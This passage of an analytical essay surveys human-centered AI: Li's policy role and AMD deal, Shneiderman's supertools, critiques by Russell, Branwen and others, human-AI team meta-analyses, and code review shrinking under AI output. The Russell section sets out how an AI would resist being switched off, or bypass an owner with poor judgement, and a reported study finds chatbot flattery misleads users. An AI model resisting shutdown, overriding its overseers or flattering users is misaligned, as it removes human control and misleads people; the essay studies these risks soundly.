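HAI's longest campaign in Washington has been for a National AI Research Resource, which would give universities and nonprofits the computing power and data that only large companies can afford. HAI proposed the resource in 2019, and Stanford scholars published a blueprint for it in 2021. According to Stanford HAI (2024), senators introduced a bill in 2023 to establish it, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024. Li told Frueh that the public sector should evaluate AI as it evaluates medicines,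 so that people can trust a product without understanding how it works.

Li opposed California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the best-known attempt to regulate the most powerful models. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if their failure to take care led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths. Li made her case in an August 2024 Fortune article, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*. She wrote that developers could not predict every misuse of a model, that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter people from building on open models, and that academic research would suffer. She also objected that the bill did not address bias and deepfakes.

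Her strongest point was about universities. Few academics would train a $100 million model, but many depend on models that large companies release, and a company worried about lawsuits might stop releasing them. Her objection to the kill switch was a less accurate reading of the bill, which required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they still controlled, so a researcher's downloaded copy would have kept working. Shneiderman also includes the ability to stop a machine in his idea of human control, so Li, a leading advocate of human-centered AI, was opposing a legal requirement for one of its basic elements.

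Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked Li and other experts for advice on what should replace it. With Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Li led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025). It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that outside researchers who probe models get legal protection, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. It takes no position on particular bills. In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

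Li's position seemed to change more than her reasons did. In the Financial Times in February 2025 she asked for policy based on "science, not science fiction", and better disclosure would supply the evidence for such policy. The California report goes further than that slogan suggests, since it says lawmakers should consider harms that nobody has yet observed. Its emphasis is still on letting outsiders see what companies are doing, whereas SB 1047 would also have ensured that someone could stop it.

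### World Labs, AMD and industry money

When Li wrote against SB 1047, she was also running World Labs, a company she had co-founded earlier in 2024. It builds "world models", which learn from video and other data how objects look and move in three dimensions. World Labs lists among its investors the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. Readers had good reason to want to know about this connection, but it does not show that the investment influenced her. Many academics without a start-up made the same arguments, and the later report recommended duties for AI companies.

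In 2026 Li's work moved further into industry. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*, reported in September that the chipmaker AMD would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. AMD had already invested in two of the company's funding rounds, as it describes in *Investing in World Labs*. AMD announced on November 16 that it had completed the purchase, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li became executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Her team will continue its own research and help AMD's engineers design future hardware, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

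The reasons Oreskovic quotes from Li are technical. She says that without dedicated hardware, AI is inefficient and "remains trapped in the digital world". World Labs' first product, Marble, turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes and is plainly a tool for the person using it. The same technology can train robots in simulation, and some of those robots may do jobs that people do now.

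In May Stanford merged HAI with its data science programme (Stanford University, *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, 2026). Landay directs the combined institute. Li is founding director, advises Stanford's president on AI, and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who became chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2018. Stanford HAI still listed Li in all these roles in late November, after the AMD purchase.

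Concern about such ties predates these appointments. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities, including Stanford, with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They argued that such funding can influence which questions academics ask, while the companies benefit from the universities' reputation for independence. By March 2024, HAI's programme for corporate partners had brought Stanford researchers $10 million in grants and $9 million in cloud computing credits.

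In the account Stanford HAI published that month, Landay's defence was that researchers learn from the problems companies face and can influence how those companies build AI. Companies can also influence researchers, so this answers only part of the concern. HAI's campaign for public computing is a better answer, because it would make researchers less dependent on corporate gifts. Openness, which Landay has made the merged institute's main commitment, is also a better answer. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era* (2026), he argues that nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing what is in it. Open data and code would let outsiders check a study regardless of who paid for it, but would not show which studies went unfunded.

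### Where the two programmes meet and conflict

Shneiderman presented his framework at Stanford in October 2019, seven months after HAI opened, and promised tools that would improve human abilities a thousandfold. He cited Li in his paper the following year. In 2022 he returned for an HAI conference called "AI in the Loop: Humans in Charge", where he asked for "super tools" and said that systems should be shut down if they were not reliable, safe and trustworthy.

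Shneiderman and Li agree that AI is a tool and that people are responsible for what it does. Shneiderman's interface rules cover details such as screen layout, on which Li's "augment, don't replace" offers an engineer little guidance. His rules protect the person at the controls, while Li's rings also include the colleague who loses a job and the neighbourhood that gets more traffic. The two have moved closer on governance, as the incident reporting and outside testing in the California report resemble the near-miss reports and independent oversight in Shneiderman's book.

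Li and Shneiderman disagree about whether AI should be modelled on human intelligence. HAI's third principle takes the human mind as a standard or at least an inspiration, whereas Shneiderman wants designers to stop imitating people. These positions are partly compatible, since a hospital monitor could recognise a fall as flexibly as a nurse would without having a face or being presented as a colleague. But in 2018 Li and Etchemendy wanted AI to have human-like depth so that it would serve people better, and Shneiderman distrusts this step from science to products.

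Not all Stanford researchers side with Li. Brynjolfsson supports Shneiderman's case against imitating humans with an economic argument. The Human Agency Scale, however, departs from Shneiderman by ranking human involvement along a single dimension, as the old levels of automation did, and by describing the machine as an equal partner at its middle level.

Brynjolfsson's concern is also broader than Shneiderman's. A warehouse robot with no human features, a clear display and a reliable stop button could satisfy all of Shneiderman's interface rules. If it handled goods as deftly as a person, the supervisor would have a supertool and the warehouse would need fewer workers. Under HAI's second principle, the robot would be a failure if it simply replaced those workers, but HAI can apply the principle only to the projects it funds, and AMD's customers can ignore it.

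## Critics and evidence as agents became capable, 2022 to 2026

By 2023 at least 27 universities had labs or institutes for human-centered AI. Lists of them included Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose founder, Stuart Russell, wants to redesign the objectives of machines rather than their interfaces. In *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?* (2023), Capel and Brereton reviewed the peer-reviewed papers that used the term or a close variant, such as "human-centered machine learning". They found "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate such systems. They grouped the research into several established clusters and two emerging areas, interaction with AI and ethical AI. They also proposed a new definition and called for AI researchers to work more closely with specialists in human-computer interaction.

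Two years later Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) reviewed the literature again and proposed a new definition. A loose definition does little harm to a research field, but it is a problem for an alignment target, which has to rule out some designs. Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, studied developers' priorities and users' experiences, and doubted that the existing principles had shifted attention from technology to people.

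### Shah and "just a tool"

Shneiderman's own version has stayed much more definite. In March 2026 he defended it in an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information. He reported the exchange to his mailing list in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), after giving a keynote at an information retrieval conference.

Shah had written in favour of agents, and in October 2025 he and Ryen White proposed a new ecosystem to make them more capable. But two months later, Shah and Lynda Tamine argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" obscures questions of agency, accountability and labour. Shneiderman wrote to Shah that only people have intentions, and that the word "agent" had caused many of the misconceptions Shah described.

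Shah agreed that an AI system is a tool, but thought that "just a tool" understated what was at stake. He argued that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and confuse who deserves credit and who is accountable, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. He added that "supertool" captured this well and that he wished he had used the term. Both men reject the idea of the machine as a colleague, but Shah's point is that users who also reject it can still come away with false beliefs.

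In the same message, Shneiderman summarises a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues that provides some evidence for this. People who received flattering answers from an AI system became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the models that gave them more. This is awkward for a theory that relies on users' choices, because users with full control over a chatbot's tone might choose flattery.

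Shneiderman's remedy is a control panel for ChatGPT. The user would still type a request first, but the screen would also show goals, styles, tones and formats to choose from. The user could refine the request in reversible steps with buttons, menus, check boxes and sliders, while AI set the defaults and made recommendations. Shneiderman says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about, and people recognise an option more easily than they recall it. He also thinks the panel would remove the suggestion of a human-like agent and make it clearer that users are responsible for the results.

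He reports no test of the panel, but he believes it would lead more people to attempt ambitious tasks and turn experts into "SuperExperts". Shah suggested finding out through a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

Shneiderman modelled the panel partly on restaurant and airline booking sites, where customers choose among a few known options. An agent that works for hours will face choices that nobody foresaw when the user pressed the button. White said after the keynote that long, complex tasks made the questions of control especially interesting. Users would also need to follow such tasks as they happen and be able to interrupt them. Shneiderman's earlier interface rules require this, but his proposal for ChatGPT focuses on how people express what they want.

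### Which humans, and what about animals?

With the hospital pump, the police override and the warehouse robot, the person in charge was not always the person most affected. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) addresses this problem by drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who understood human existence as essentially political. On this view, people are more than users with tasks to complete, and even a good interface does not give them a say in which systems their society adopts.

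Defenders can point to Landay's community and society levels, or to the regulators in Shneiderman's outer layer of governance. These widen the group that developers must consider, but developers still need more than the term "human-centered" to decide between a supervisor's interests and a worker's when they conflict.

The philosopher Peter Singer and Tse Yip Fai object that the whole field leaves out animals. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (2023), they found no discussion of animals in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics, and found it in only seven of more than 200 papers and books on AI, its ethics and alignment. Of 72 statements of AI principles, only the Serbian government's discussed animals. Writers far more often mentioned the welfare of conscious machines, which Singer and Tse called "so far merely hypothetical".

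These counts establish neglect, but whether it matters depends on how AI affects animals, which Singer and Tse examine in *AI Ethics*. Faunalytics' *Bringing Animals Into AI Ethics* summarises research on how AI might detect suffering that animals cannot report, but the same technology could let a factory farm pack in more animals. Like the warehouse robot, such a system could pass the usual tests of human-centered AI, even if it made the animals' lives worse.

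Tse returned to the subject in Nautilus in December 2025, writing that chatbots and robots had set back animal welfare but could still advance it. That month the Discovery Institute's *Peter Singer Decries AI "Speciesism"* (2025) dismissed the charge of speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species, as misanthropic. The article also mocked the comparison with racism, but mockery does not explain why an animal's suffering should count for less.

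A better reply is that "human" identifies who is responsible. Hens cannot set a machine's aims or answer for its results, so people must, and people can be responsible for cruelty to hens. That works for one half of human-centered AI, but the other half, that AI should serve people and extend their abilities, gives the farmer no reason to accept lower output for the hens' sake. Anyone who wants to protect the hens has to add a duty that human-centered AI does not supply.

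### Russell: a team needs compatible aims

Russell's objection would remain even if everyone agreed on whose interests count. In a list of inadequate answers to the risks of superintelligent AI, Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, includes the hope that people and machines will simply work in teams. His reply is that "value misalignment precludes teamwork". His reasons are clearer in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 essay taken from his book *Human Compatible*. Together, the two pieces give this argument:

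1. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it.
2. People cannot specify everything they care about completely and correctly.
3. A highly capable machine with a faulty objective can therefore do great harm while doing what its instructions literally require.
4. The machine cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine will act to prevent that. It needs no survival instinct. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if it is "dead".
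5. People and a machine with conflicting aims are not a team. To propose teamwork as the solution is to assume that somebody has already made the machine's aims fit.

Shneiderman could accept the last step, since he has long told designers not to build teammates. The fourth is a more serious problem for his programme, because a stop button gives people control only if the machine does not interfere with it.

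Russell wants to replace the standard model with machines whose only purpose is to realise human values. Such a machine would begin uncertain about what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Its uncertainty gives it a reason not to disable its off-switch. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that a plan is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the owner would allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0).

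The argument also depends on people judging well. With these invented numbers, if the owner judges correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* − 4, which is better than acting at once only when *q* is above 0.6. A machine with good aims might therefore have reason to bypass an owner with poor judgement.

Jakob Nielsen, a veteran usability specialist, expects superintelligence around 2030 but thinks people will stay in charge (Nielsen 2026, in *UX Roundup*). He argues that evolution gave animals the drive to dominate and survive, whereas AI has no desires and "will do what it is told". Russell had already answered a similar claim by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. The fourth step requires only an objective, and in the third step the machine causes harm by doing what people told it to do.

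Limiting what machines can do is more promising. A camera has so few possible actions that a mistaken objective could not lead it to prevent people from switching it off. Similar limits protect most of Shneiderman's examples. They offer less protection with a general-purpose agent that can write and run its own software, and removing those abilities would make the agent much less useful.

Direct exchanges between the two camps are rare. Russell came close in an essay responding to digital humanism, a movement to shape technology around human values and needs. He proposed to go further, writing that machines must respond to those values and needs "whatever they are", because people cannot always articulate them. He does not mean that everyone shares the same values, an idea he rejected in a reply quoted in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*.

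Shneiderman's work suggests an answer that Russell does not discuss there. People often discover what they want by trying something, looking at the result and undoing it. Direct manipulation supports this process without requiring a machine that models its user's values. But it depends on users being able to see and reverse mistakes, and Russell worries most about mistakes they can neither see nor reverse.

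### Branwen: why tools give way to agents

Holden Karnofsky, then best known as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related case for tools in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays routes but leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks people will not keep to this arrangement, and argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence.

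The economic argument for removing people from a process is that the slowest step limits how much faster the process can get. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. In general, if the person takes a fraction *h* of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*h*. As the software improves, removing the person becomes more valuable, and may be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in some respects. Customers also want results more than advice.

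Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which players may consult chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The second argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study or which experiment to run, while a tool is limited to the data people give it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it can match any tool. This is true only if the agent has learned when not to act, and matching a tool's performance does not make an agent as safe.

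Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". If so, a designer's preference for tools will not last in a competitive market unless rules or liability bind competitors too. Branwen also points readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that specialised tools will win economically. The market has since moved toward agents, as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, observes that companies are building agents because users want them. Nielsen, who is far more cheerful about AI, reported "explosive growth" in the use of agents by people who are not software developers.

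Part of Branwen's argument does not apply to Shneiderman's supertools, because Branwen's tools only provide information, whereas a supertool can cut tissue or wash dishes. A supertool also does not have to wait for approval at every step. An elevator passenger, for example, presses one button and the machine does the rest. But software that works alone for a day after one typed instruction fits the definition of an agent, whatever its maker calls it. It is then more useful to ask whether the person can follow and stop the work, and each pause that lets them do so takes time. Shneiderman's governance scheme could require companies to accept these delays, but it would need enforceable rules of the kind Li opposed in SB 1047.

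### Are people with AI better than either alone?

If people reliably improved the machine's results, companies would have a commercial reason to keep them involved. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested whether people do improve results by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The comparisons use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

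People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the average gain was 0.19. That figure came from only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

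The relative skill of people and AI mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Both results appeared in one of the experiments, which used the same design for two tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

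In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This would explain why giving people the final say improved results in the bird task but worsened them in the review task. It also points to the weakness in Russell's off-switch, which relies on people to recognise a bad plan.

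Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, drawing on 420 papers, and found the same pattern:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
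| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The tasks differ and the margins of error overlap, so the larger deficit does not show that teamwork has become worse. Only 54 experiments in the new analysis tested the AI alone, and removing eight outliers shrinks the deficit to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from a different model family found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers it checked.

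In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance. AI explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Studies that used these methods may have differed in other ways, so new experiments would have to confirm that the methods caused the improvement.

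Together, the results support Shneiderman's claim that AI can raise human performance, but not the stronger hope that human control usually improves on what the machine would do alone. A hospital may still accept slightly worse average results so that a doctor can answer for each decision, and it may not know in advance whether the doctor or the machine is better. But it should then justify the doctor's role by responsibility or protection against rare disasters, which average scores do not measure.

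### Human review when output doubles

The experiments mostly capture a single encounter with AI, but at work the volume of output also changes. In a survey of software developers, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent users said generative AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. Nielsen describes a 2026 survey by Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi of 217 designers, 71% of whom spent significantly more time evaluating and selecting AI output than creating original work.

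*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company rather than recollections. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests the company accepted per engineer each month.

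The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The typical request also grew from 35 lines to 61. He and his colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold gain to AI use itself. They are less sure of the exact size of that gain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

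Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved by a person without comment. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Together, these figures imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

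The engineers formally kept control, since they could still open a change, object to it or reject it, but they had too little time to do so for most changes. This is Bainbridge's problem of the operator who cannot keep up with the machine, and it also fits Branwen's prediction. Human review became the slowest step, and the company kept pace by having work bypass it.

The code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that the automated reviewers were good enough, in which case much of the human checking was unnecessary. But these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, so they are too weak to count as the proof Shneiderman requires before people reduce their oversight.

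This was one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so others may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers. Its target counted accepted changes, whether or not anyone had read them. He and his colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer check.
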